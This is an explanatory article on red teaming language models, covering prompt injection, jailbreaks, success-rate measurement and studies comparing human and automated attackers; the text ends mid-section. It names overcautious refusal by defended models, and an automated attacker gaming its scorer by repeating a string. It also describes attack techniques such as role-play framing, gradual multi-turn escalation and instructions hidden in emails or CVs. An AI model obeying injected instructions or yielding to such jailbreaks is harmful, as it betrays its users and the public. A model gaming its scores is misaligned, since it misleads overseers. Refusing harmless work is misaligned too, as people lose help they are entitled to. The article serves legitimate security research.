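# Red teaming language models with prompt injection and jailbreaks: human testers and AI attackers compared

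## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and red teaming: the terms and the measurements

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find and report its weaknesses. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it mostly means writing text that makes a model misbehave. The model may give help that its developer trained it to refuse, or follow instructions that a stranger put in a web page it opened. At first, people did almost all of this work. Since 2022, language models have taken over a growing share of it, and some developers now use both human and AI attackers to test the same products. It is hard to say which finds more weaknesses, because the answer depends on how success is defined and on what each attacker is allowed to see and try.

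### One stream of text

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In a commercial product, that text has several authors. The application's developer writes a system message with general instructions and limits, and the user types a request. If the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools, for example by browsing, sending email or running code, the text also includes web pages and emails that neither the developer nor the user wrote. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes all this text, together with the model's own earlier output, as one continuous stream. Only short markers, called role tags, separate one author's words from the next.

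The tags are meant to rank instructions by authority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked the system message highest, followed by the user's messages and then the output of tools. They trained one of OpenAI's models to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. Developers of modern agents do the same, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026). The model can still fail to follow the ranking, because it is only learned behaviour. It also has to judge which lower-ranking instructions to follow. A car dealer's chatbot should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish, even if the dealer never mentioned Spanish, but not when the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar. A model that ignored every lower-ranking instruction would resist injection but be of little use. Wallace and colleagues found that their trained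 model sometimes refused harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal.

Ye and colleagues examined the internal activity of several models to find out why the habit fails. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify which role a model assigns to each token. In a short conversation about gardening, the probes gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, and still identified them as reasoning after the researchers had tagged the entire conversation as the user's. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. The models seem to assign roles based more on a passage's style than on its tag, so they can give a stranger's text the authority of a user or a developer.

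### Injection and jailbreak

The phrase "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Someone used it on Twitter in May, and the programmer Simon Willison popularized it in September, a day after Riley Goodside posted some odd results from GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model. Goodside had asked the model to translate an English text into French. The text contained an instruction to print a joke instead, and the model printed the joke. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) saw this as a security hole because programmers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and the user's words into one string.

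Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database code into a field such as the one for a user name, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this is because models make no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predict the next token. On that view, a complete fix may never come, and designers should limit the damage a successful injection can do.

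The translation trick is a direct prompt injection, in which a user's message makes a model break the higher-ranking instructions of its developer or operator. In an indirect prompt injection, the model follows instructions in outside content, such as an email or a web page, against its user's wishes. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The candidate never interacts with the model, and the victim is the recruiter using it. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues published the first systematic study of the problem and demonstrated attacks on applications they had built for the purpose and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

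A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model trained not to write spam might refuse a direct request for it, but write the same text when the user asks for it as a prop in a short story. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists rewording, role-play and indirection as ways of getting round such refusals. The attacker is the user, as in a direct injection, but a jailbreak gets past trained behaviour and need not contradict any instruction in the conversation. Researchers call a jailbreak universal when one technique works across most or all of a set of forbidden requests, though each study sets its own threshold for "most".

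Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap. A user who imitates a system message to get forbidden help is arguably doing both. But jailbreaks usually concern harm to the public, such as instructions for a weapon, while an indirect injection harms the person whose mail or files the agent can reach. This difference also makes injection results easier to judge, because a tester can tell whether an agent forwarded an email much more easily than whether a page of chemistry is dangerous.

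### Red teams and the people in them

Red teams began in the United States in the 1960s, when analysts played the Soviet side in military simulations. Computer security later borrowed the term for employees or contractors who break into an organisation's own network, within agreed limits, and report to the people who can repair it. AI developers adopted the same practice of working with permission, taking an adversary's point of view and reporting the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs and threats to infrastructure. *STAR* (2024) adopts this definition and adds that red teamers differ from ordinary users in that they intend to elicit bad behaviour. Much AI red teaming is narrower than red teaming in computer security, because it tests what a model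 writes but not the surrounding software.

"Human red teamer" can mean very different people. A penetration tester is a security professional hired to break into a particular system. The tester looks for the easiest way in, which may well be in the software around the model, and describes it so that engineers can close it. Crowd workers do short paid tasks online. They are numerous and varied, but they usually have no special training and have a reason to work fast. A subject expert, such as a virologist, may have little practice in deceiving models but can tell whether an answer would really help someone do harm. Prize competitors choose to take part, often because they are good at it, and they earn money only under the competition's scoring rule, so they produce whatever kind of attack the rule rewards. A result in which a machine beats or loses to "humans" means little unless the reader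 knows which of these people took part and how long they had.

### People and a model as attackers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first large studies with human attackers. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States and collected 38,961 attacks. Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The researchers asked workers to choose their own topics and try to make an AI assistant behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, about 35% of the attacks succeeded.

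Giving workers two replies to choose between doubled the chance of catching a bad one, and their choices also provided training data for safer assistants. Ganguli and colleagues used the choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is, then used that model to build two kinds of assistant. One generated sixteen replies each time and kept the two that scored as least harmful. The other learned to write high-scoring replies through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and a numerical reward strengthens whatever worked. The assistant that filtered its replies was the hardest to attack at every size, though the researchers suspected that this was partly because it gave evasive answers. The one trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as it grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This finding is weaker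 than it looks because the trend appears in the harmlessness scores, which the assistant was trained to raise, but not in the workers' own ratings.

Around 50 of the study's workers wrote about 80% of the attacks. Some workers reused a sentence pattern and changed a word or two each time, which made sense when they were paid per task but was a poor way to explore a model. None of the workers tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had trained partly on code, and the researchers' informal testing found role-play attacks that the public dataset lacks. Some workers asked about weapons or drug chemistry, and nobody knew whether they could tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. Three reviewers then rated a sample of 1,000 attacks again. Their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose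 to 0.55 when only the reviewers were compared and the five-point rating was replaced with a yes or no.

A few months earlier, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had used a language model as the attacker instead of human testers. The attacker writes a test question, the target model replies, and a classifier checks whether the reply is offensive. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and Gopher also wrote the questions. In the simplest version, Gopher wrote 500,000 questions from a one-line request, without any feedback. The classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

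Perez and colleagues then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's verdict as the reward. The strongest version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but it relied largely on one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. When an automated attacker keeps reusing one successful trick instead of finding others, this is called mode collapse. To limit it, the researchers penalised the attacker for moving too far from the model it had started as. A stronger penalty made the questions more varied but less often successful. With a suitable penalty, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. However, 36% of the human questions were openly offensive, compared with at most 19% for any machine method and 2.3% for the simplest. The researchers took this to suggest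 that people and machines find different failures. That is plausible, but a difference in the tone of the questions is only indirect evidence about the weaknesses they expose.

### Propose, score, select, update

People and programs attack in much the same pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a test of twelve published defences, divide it into four steps:

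- **Propose:** the attacker writes one or more candidate attacks.
- **Score:** the attacker tries them on the defender model, the model under attack, and gauges how close each came to the goal.
- **Select:** the attacker keeps the promising ones.
- **Update:** the attacker changes something in the light of the result, and goes round again.

A human tester may score an attack by reading the reply and noticing that the model hesitated before it refused, and then update by thinking of a better attack. An automated red-teamer, a program or model that writes, tests and revises attacks without a person writing each one, needs a number or a written comment as its score. It can update through search, storing its best attempts and using a language model to write variations on them, or through reinforcement learning, which changes the attacking model itself. The first experiment by Perez and colleagues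 had no update step, since each of the 500,000 questions was independent of the rest. Mode collapse appeared when they added an update step through reinforcement learning.

The loop also distinguishes two ways of testing a defence. A static attack set is a list of known attacks that the tester replays unchanged against a model. An adaptive attack is revised by the attacker in response to the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence is not robust if any adaptive version of the loop defeats it. A defence that withstands an adaptive attack is not necessarily robust, because the attacker may have lacked skill or time.

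How well the scoring step works depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which small change to the input would push the output in the desired direction. This is powerful in principle but slow. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known method that takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each, to tune a string of twenty tokens. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and look at what comes back. Sometimes the response includes the probabilities the model gave to each possible token, which let the attacker tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In the most restricted case, which is the usual one for members of the public, the attacker sees only the finished text.

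Query access and knowledge of the defence can also decide the outcome of a comparison. Query access means being allowed to try attacks on the defender model and see its responses before submitting a final attack. OpenAI's automated attacker in *GPT-Red* had a limited number of queries and often saw token probabilities, which a person typing into a web page normally does not see. If only one side can practise, the result reflects that practice as well as the attacker's ability.

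### Three success rates

The attack success rate is the share of either attempts or scenarios in which an attack works, and the two figures can differ widely. A scenario is one test set-up, with a task, a place where the attacker may write, and a definition of success. The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The rate within a fixed number of tries is the same share, but every attacker is allowed the same number of attempts on each scenario, for example ten.

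If ten scenarios are each attacked 100 times and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per scenario, which is the share of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeds, depends on how those 20 successes are distributed. It is 20% if two scenarios have ten successes each, and 100% if all ten scenarios have two each.

If each try on a scenario succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In the first case, *p* is 0.1 in two scenarios and zero in the other eight. Ten tries have about a 65% chance of breaking each of the two weak scenarios, so the average across all ten scenarios is 13%. In the second case, *p* is 0.02 everywhere, and ten tries have about an 18% chance of breaking any given scenario.

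| Where the 20 successes fall | Per attempt | Within 10 tries (expected) | Per scenario, after 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in each of two scenarios | 2% | 13% | 20% |
| Two in each of ten scenarios | 2% | 18% | 100% |

Real attackers learn from their failures, so their tenth attempt is usually better than their first, and the formula understates what they can do. The rate per attempt measures the risk from an attacker who has a single chance to plant an instruction in an email, but if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, the risk is closer to the rate per scenario. An engineer who has to repair the system mostly wants to know in which scenarios the attacks succeeded, and how.

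Mixing the rates has produced false comparisons in published work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported 89% success for its new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one against the same model. The older method had one response per request in which to succeed, while the new one had 392. With 392 responses, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small version of Meta's Llama 2 and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. A large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best of them on that model. The judges in the two experiments were not identical, so the five-point difference is not a precise measure, but much of the success credited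 to the jailbreak may have come from repeated sampling.

Red teaming does not always need to measure an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a single working attack proves a weakness exists, and this may be enough for a repair. But to claim that one system is safer than another, or one attacker better, testers need to use the same kind of goals, the same number of tries and the same standard of success.

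### The judge

The judge is the program, model or person that applies that standard to decide whether an attack succeeded. Judging attacks on agents can be simple. Ye and colleagues, for example, counted a success when the agent uploaded a private file to an outside server, which a program can check. For jailbreaks, the judge has to decide whether a text is harmful, and people who read the same text disagree, as the reviewers at Anthropic did.

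A judge can miss real successes and count failures as successes. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the reported rate will on average be *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two hypothetical systems, both with a true rate of 50%, under a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, which would result, for example, from *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 for the first system and *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 for the second. The second system looks worse because the judge mostly misses successes on the first system and mostly counts failures as successes on the second.

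False alarms distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes. The reported rate is then 0.9% plus 4.95%, nearly six times the true rate. Most of the reported successes would be mistakes, and a team that used them to decide what to fix would spend time on weaknesses that don't exist.

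Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the choice of judge affects reported success rates. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. They applied eight judges from these papers to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2, partly because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs as successful attacks. The hand labels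 come from one person and are more a reference point than the truth, but the disagreement among the judges does not depend on them.

Even with a single judge, the success rate depends on which scores count as success. When Wan and colleagues had one judge rate the responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or higher and 1.3% counting only scores of 5.

Automated attackers train against the scoring and may learn to exploit its faults. Nasr and colleagues saw one raise its score by repeating a string many times, which exploited a quirk of language models and revealed nothing about the defence under test, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. Scoring errors can also be more common for some attackers than for others. Some automated methods produce strings unlike natural language, and Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that these more often draw confused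 replies, which a judge mistakes for successes. They recommend that researchers report a judge's errors separately for each target model and attack method. In a comparison of human and automated attackers, that means checking a sample of each side's successes by hand.

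## Two early comparisons of people and automated attacks, with opposite results

Two studies compared human and automated attackers and reached opposite results. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that experienced red-teamers broke defences that most automated attacks rarely broke. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that people who automated their attacks solved more security puzzles than people who typed every message themselves. Each result suited the business of the company that produced it. Scale AI, where Li and colleagues did their work, sells red teaming by human testers. Dreadnode, which employed Mulla and colleagues, develops software for automated attacks.

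### HarmBench

Li and colleagues took their attack goals from HarmBench, a public benchmark for automated jailbreaks. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups, so their results could not be compared. The number of tokens the defender model generated before its answer was judged could alone change a success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed that number and supplied a common list of 510 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse, such as writing malware or harassing someone. Researchers may tune their attacks and defences on 100 of these behaviours, and the other 410 are reserved for testing.

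In a HarmBench test, the attack method writes a message designed to produce one of the behaviours. The defender model gives one response, always choosing the most probable next token, and a classifier judges it. The attack succeeds if the model did what the message asked or clearly tried to. Malware that doesn't run still counts, because the benchmark measures whether the model refuses, not its skill. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. Every model was weak against at least one method, though none of the methods did well against all the models.

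This format does not allow conversation. People contributed little to it beyond a set of jailbreaks they had already written, which served as one of the 18 methods.

### Experienced red-teamers against four defences

Li and colleagues used 240 of the text behaviours in the test set, leaving out those about copyright. They tested four defences, all built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. RR and CYGNET use "circuit breakers", a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT (latent adversarial training) teaches a model to keep refusing while the trainers disturb its internal activity. DERTA teaches a model to stop and refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

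Li and colleagues compared the human testers with six automated attacks from HarmBench, run with their default settings. Four had access only to the model's output, and two had white-box access. Each delivered its attack in a single turn, meaning one message and the model's response. Li and colleagues also combined the six, counting a behaviour as broken if any of them had broken it.

Most of the human attackers had tested at least three leading language models before their release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. They worked in a chat window, without access to the model's parameters or token probabilities, and could send as many messages as they liked within 30 minutes. Up to three people could attack the same behaviour, since another red-teamer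 started from scratch if one got only part of the way, and a further red-teamer could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success.

| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% (developers' own tests) | 0.0% (developers' own tests) |

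The figures are the share of the 240 behaviours on which an attack succeeded. In their abstract, Li and colleagues report that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, at least if each automated attack on LAT is counted separately. Against RR, people succeeded on only about half the behaviours, and DERTA was already weak against the automated attacks. The CYGNET comparison is also less exact than the others. Because CYGNET is a closed product, Li and colleagues took its automated results from the developers' paper, and they warn that the two tests may have used different system messages.

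The judging probably did not favour the people. A human attack counted only if the red-teamer, a reviewer and OpenAI's model GPT-4o all accepted it, and GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o judged the responses first, and people then checked the ones it had flagged. They rejected 166 of these as harmless, often because the response covered only part of the request or was unrelated to it.

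The defences also ranked differently under human and automated attack. CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks, but people broke it more often. A developer who relied only on the automated results could have chosen the defence that was weaker against people.

In a survey afterwards, some red-teamers said they would not want to use the defended models. One said that RR could start a normal answer to a general question about what doctors do, then turn to gibberish as soon as the answer mentioned disease. Attack success rates do not measure this form of over-refusal.

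Li and colleagues ran a separate test on unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model rather than teach the model to withhold it. They applied a method called RMU to the same Llama model and asked attackers to recover the answers to 43 questions about biology that could be used for both research and weapons. People recovered 51.2% of the answers, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined and 11.6% for the best of them. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and had struggled with the 30-minute limit, so Li and colleagues removed it. The red-teamers spent 240 hours in all, or about eleven hours for each of the 22 answers they recovered. The results show that much of the knowledge was still in the model, but they are a poor measure of how much better people are at extracting it, because the sample is small and the human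 and automated attacks involved such different amounts of effort.

Scale published the successful attacks as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, which contains 2,912 prompts across 537 jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, the dataset lists the main tactic, the time it took and the red-teamer's comments. Scale removed the models' replies and the most sensitive material. Because the dataset contains only successes, it doesn't show how often a tactic fails.

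About 92% of the human testers' successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, while the automated attacks were all limited to a single turn. Crescendo, an automated attack that holds a conversation, already existed, but its code was not public when Li and colleagues ran their tests. They say their results are not a one-to-one comparison and do not show that human red teaming is superior.

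### Manual and automated attempts on Crucible

Crucible is a free website, run by Dreadnode, where people practise attacks on AI systems. In a typical challenge, the operator has told a language model not to reveal a string of characters, called a flag, and the user has to get the model to reveal it. The platform can check automatically whether a user has found the flag. Most of these attacks are direct prompt injections. Many of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, which were already old when the study appeared.

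Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users could type into a chat window or send messages from a program of their own, for which the site provided sample code. The researchers worked out from the users' behaviour which attempts were automated. They began by grouping attempts into sessions, starting a new one whenever a user paused for more than five minutes, and then classified the sessions in three steps:

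- **Fixed rules:** a session with more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten messages or fewer counted as manual.
- **A trained classifier:** a program learned from the sessions already labelled and estimated how likely each of the others was to be automated. It relied most on the number of messages, the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing.
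- **Language models as judges:** Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o read the sessions that the classifier had picked out as likely to be automated. Claude marked 580 sessions as automated and GPT-4o marked 881.

Mulla and colleagues classified about 4% of the 19,823 sessions as automated. They think this mistakenly includes some manual sessions in which a person typed at a steady pace.

The main result is a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. Each rate is the share of user-challenge pairs in which the user ever found the flag, so someone who tried four challenges appears four times. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The dataset contains about 6,630 pairs, and 347 of them (5.2%) involved automation. The abstract gives this 5.2% as the share of users who automated.

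A pair counted as automated if any of its sessions did, so a user who ran a program without success and then found the flag by hand would count as a success for automation. In 187 of the 347 automated pairs, the user had also attacked by hand, and 63.1% of these pairs succeeded. The other 160 were purely automated, and 76.9% succeeded.

Manual users were often faster when they succeeded. Mulla and colleagues put the difference at 5.2 times, although their reported medians, 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 for automated ones, give a ratio of nearly eight. They point out that this comparison is biased, because someone who can solve a challenge in a few minutes has no reason to write a program for it, so quick solutions to easy challenges end up in the manual group.

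### Who chose to automate

Users chose for themselves whether to automate their attacks, which also affects the success rates. To automate an attack, a user had to know how to program and care enough about the challenge to make the effort. The manual group included everyone else who visited the site, some of whom came through events such as the Black Hat security conference. Of all users, 41.1% never solved a challenge. If the people who wrote programs were also better at attacking models, they might have done better than the rest even without automation.

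Persistence has a similar effect, which the classification strengthens. The rules label every session of ten messages or fewer as manual, so a visitor who sent three messages and left counts as a manual failure. A user who kept returning to a challenge had more chances to solve it, and also more sessions in which they might use a program or be wrongly classified as using one.

Automated sessions also averaged far more attempts than manual ones, 472.5 compared with 8. If every attempt had the same 1.97% chance of success, 8 attempts would find the flag about 15% of the time and 472 would almost always find it. The actual chance per attempt ranged from 0.03% on the hardest challenge to 28% on the easiest, and most people tried more than one session. Even so, the number of attempts alone would give automation a large advantage, even if its attempts were no better than a person's.

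Some of the bias would instead lower the automated success rate, because users had more reason to automate on hard challenges. Comparing success rates within each challenge removes this problem, and automation had the higher rate on 25 of the 30. However, these comparisons do not remove the differences in skill and persistence, and many of them depend on very few people. On two challenges, a single user accounted for all the automated successes.

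Mulla and colleagues did not assign the method at random, or even compare the same users with and without programs, so they could not separate the effect of automation from differences between the users who chose it and those who didn't. Their data supports the conclusion that users who automated solved more challenges, but not that automation would raise anyone else's success rate by 22 points.

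Dreadnode's next study, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), tested only language models, so its results did not depend on which people chose to automate. The models wrote and ran their own code to attempt 70 Crucible challenges. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges (61%) at least once in ten runs and succeeded in 46.9% of all its runs. Dawson and colleagues report that models were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. That ratio may overstate the models' advantage if the human times come from the same records as the earlier study, where times ran from a user's first attempt to the solution and included all breaks, even overnight ones.

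### Why the results differ

| | Li and colleagues | Mulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Harmful answers to 240 requests | Mostly secret strings, in 30 challenges |
| People | Experienced testers | Anyone who signed up |
| Automation | Six published attacks with default settings | Users' own programs, often combined with manual attempts |
| Limits | People had 30 minutes each and any number of turns, programs one turn | No common limit on time or attempts |
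| Judge | Human reviewers and GPT-4o | Automatic check of the flag |

Scale compared skilled people with off-the-shelf programs, while Dreadnode compared two groups of people, those who could write programs and those who couldn't. This difference alone could have produced the opposite results. Later studies made closer comparisons, including a 2025 competition, in which people again did better, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-Red, a model trained to attack.

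The goals also suited different methods. A program looking for a flag can check immediately whether it has succeeded, so it can send hundreds of variations without anyone reading the replies. Mulla and colleagues describe a session in which the program failed 613 times before succeeding, long after a person would probably have given up. Harmful answers are harder to recognise because they may be incomplete, evasive or off the subject. A person who reads one can see what is missing and ask for it in the next message.

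Many trials are not enough if they all take a form that the defence resists. GCG, one of the white-box attacks in Scale's study, searches through a very large number of strings for each request, yet it broke RR on only 2.9% of the behaviours. It looks for a single message that works, and circuit breakers are good at stopping single messages. The red-teamers made far fewer trials, but they could change the course of the conversation after each reply.

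### One turn or many

Scale's study could not show whether its red-teamers did better because they were people or because they had more turns. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested the RR model with an automated version of Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden subject. They allowed the attacking model up to ten turns and made 20 attempts at each of ten requests, and 54.2% of the attempts succeeded. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. Scale's red-teamers had succeeded on 51.7% of behaviours, but they worked on different requests, and their rate is per behaviour, not per attempt. The automated judge in the Microsoft study also sometimes disagreed with the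 researchers about what counted as success. Even so, the automated multi-turn attack did far better against RR than the automated single-turn attacks had, so much of the human advantage on RR probably came from having more turns.

Splitting a fixed text into several messages has a much smaller effect. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) sent eight models the same content as one message and as a conversation, without adapting it to the replies. The attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time as one message and 24.1% as a conversation, but some worked in only one format. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, no attack worked only as a conversation.

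Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, merged the human conversations from Scale's dataset into single prompts and reported success rates of 70.6% to 95.9%, up to 17.5 percentage points higher than the original conversations. They used the best of three versions of each prompt, which raises the rate, but the result still suggests that the red-teamers needed the conversation mainly to discover what would work, and that the attack could then succeed in a single prompt.

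Bullwinkel and colleagues found a possible reason in the model's internal activity. They trained probes to recognise harmful content and applied them to the final answers of five successful conversations. The probes classed less of the same answer as harmful when the model was given more of the earlier conversation. The markers that separate turns made almost no difference. The accumulated context seems to make the model represent a harmful answer as harmless, and defence training on short, openly harmful requests does not prepare a model for this.

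Tests on newer models confirm that a single-turn result is a poor guide to how well a model will resist attacks over a conversation. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks for *Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco, which sells security products for AI. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% with multi-turn attacks, and against Gemini 3 Pro it rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.91% to 30.85%. The single-turn and multi-turn attacks used different tactics, so the number of turns alone does not explain the differences. But eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 percentage points in one direction or the other, and a buyer who saw only the single-turn results would have ranked the models differently.

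*MultiBreak* (2026) more closely compares single prompts and conversations with the same harmful aims. The conversations exposed more failures, and longer ones succeeded more often. However, a different tool wrote the single prompts, so its quality may explain part of the difference.

The number of turns an attacker needs depends heavily on the model. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), an automated multi-turn attack took an average of 1.0 turns against Mistral Large 3 and 22.7 against MiniMax M2. The weakest models complied with the first message. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in private before it replies, cut the attack's success rate against one model from 97% to 42%. Conley and Chang saw a similar drop in the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, from 88.30% to 43.47%, when they switched reasoning on.

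Multi-turn attacks are also harder to compare fairly, because the attacker can retry, go back or start again. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five automated multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours, first with each method's original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the defender model, and then with at most ten exchanges and no restarts for every method. Against GPT-4o, the tighter limit cut the success rate of a method called ActorBreaker from 64.8% to 30.8%, while Crescendo's rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. The judge mattered even more for some methods. Under its own judge and original settings, a method called Foot-in-the-Door succeeded on 86.8% of the behaviours, but on only 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Crescendo ranked fourth of the five against GPT-4o with the original settings and judges, but first when every method had the same limits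 and the same three judges.

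## Microsoft's product testing: penetration testers, scanning tools and repairs

The studies by Scale and Dreadnode measured how often attacks succeed. A company that tests its own product mainly wants to know which failures could hurt someone, so that its engineers can repair them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team does this.

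Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fool older kinds of machine learning. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the company began building language models into its products, and the team increasingly tested for harmful content as well. It still does classic penetration testing, such as attempts to steal data or run code on a server. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including bare models and applications that connect a model to other software. The team finds and reports weaknesses but leaves repairs to each product's engineers.

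Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report success rates or how many weaknesses people and automated tools each found. Their account therefore cannot show which kind of attacker is better, but it describes how professional testers divide the work.

### Working backwards from harm

The team starts by asking what harm a product could do, then works out how someone could cause it. In the team's experience, this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of attacks. What to test depends partly on what the model can do. A small model that cannot read encoded text will not follow instructions hidden in it, so testing for that weakness would waste time. Among Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed users' instructions more closely, which makes a model more helpful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. The product's purpose matters too, since a model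 can do far more damage when summarising patient records than when helping someone write fiction.

For each finding, the team records the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. Suppose a scammer hides instructions in an email, and the AI assistant that summarises it shows the recipient a malicious link. The actor is the scammer, the technique is an indirect prompt injection, and the weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data. Recording the weakness separately from the technique helps engineers, because blocking one email would leave the weakness in place.

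The actor can be an ordinary user rather than an attacker. In one case study, testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. The weakness was poor safety training, and the possible consequence was harm to the user's mental health. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when it reaches a person who did nothing to provoke it, and point out that most research on attacks and defences overlooks such cases.

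### Testing more than the model

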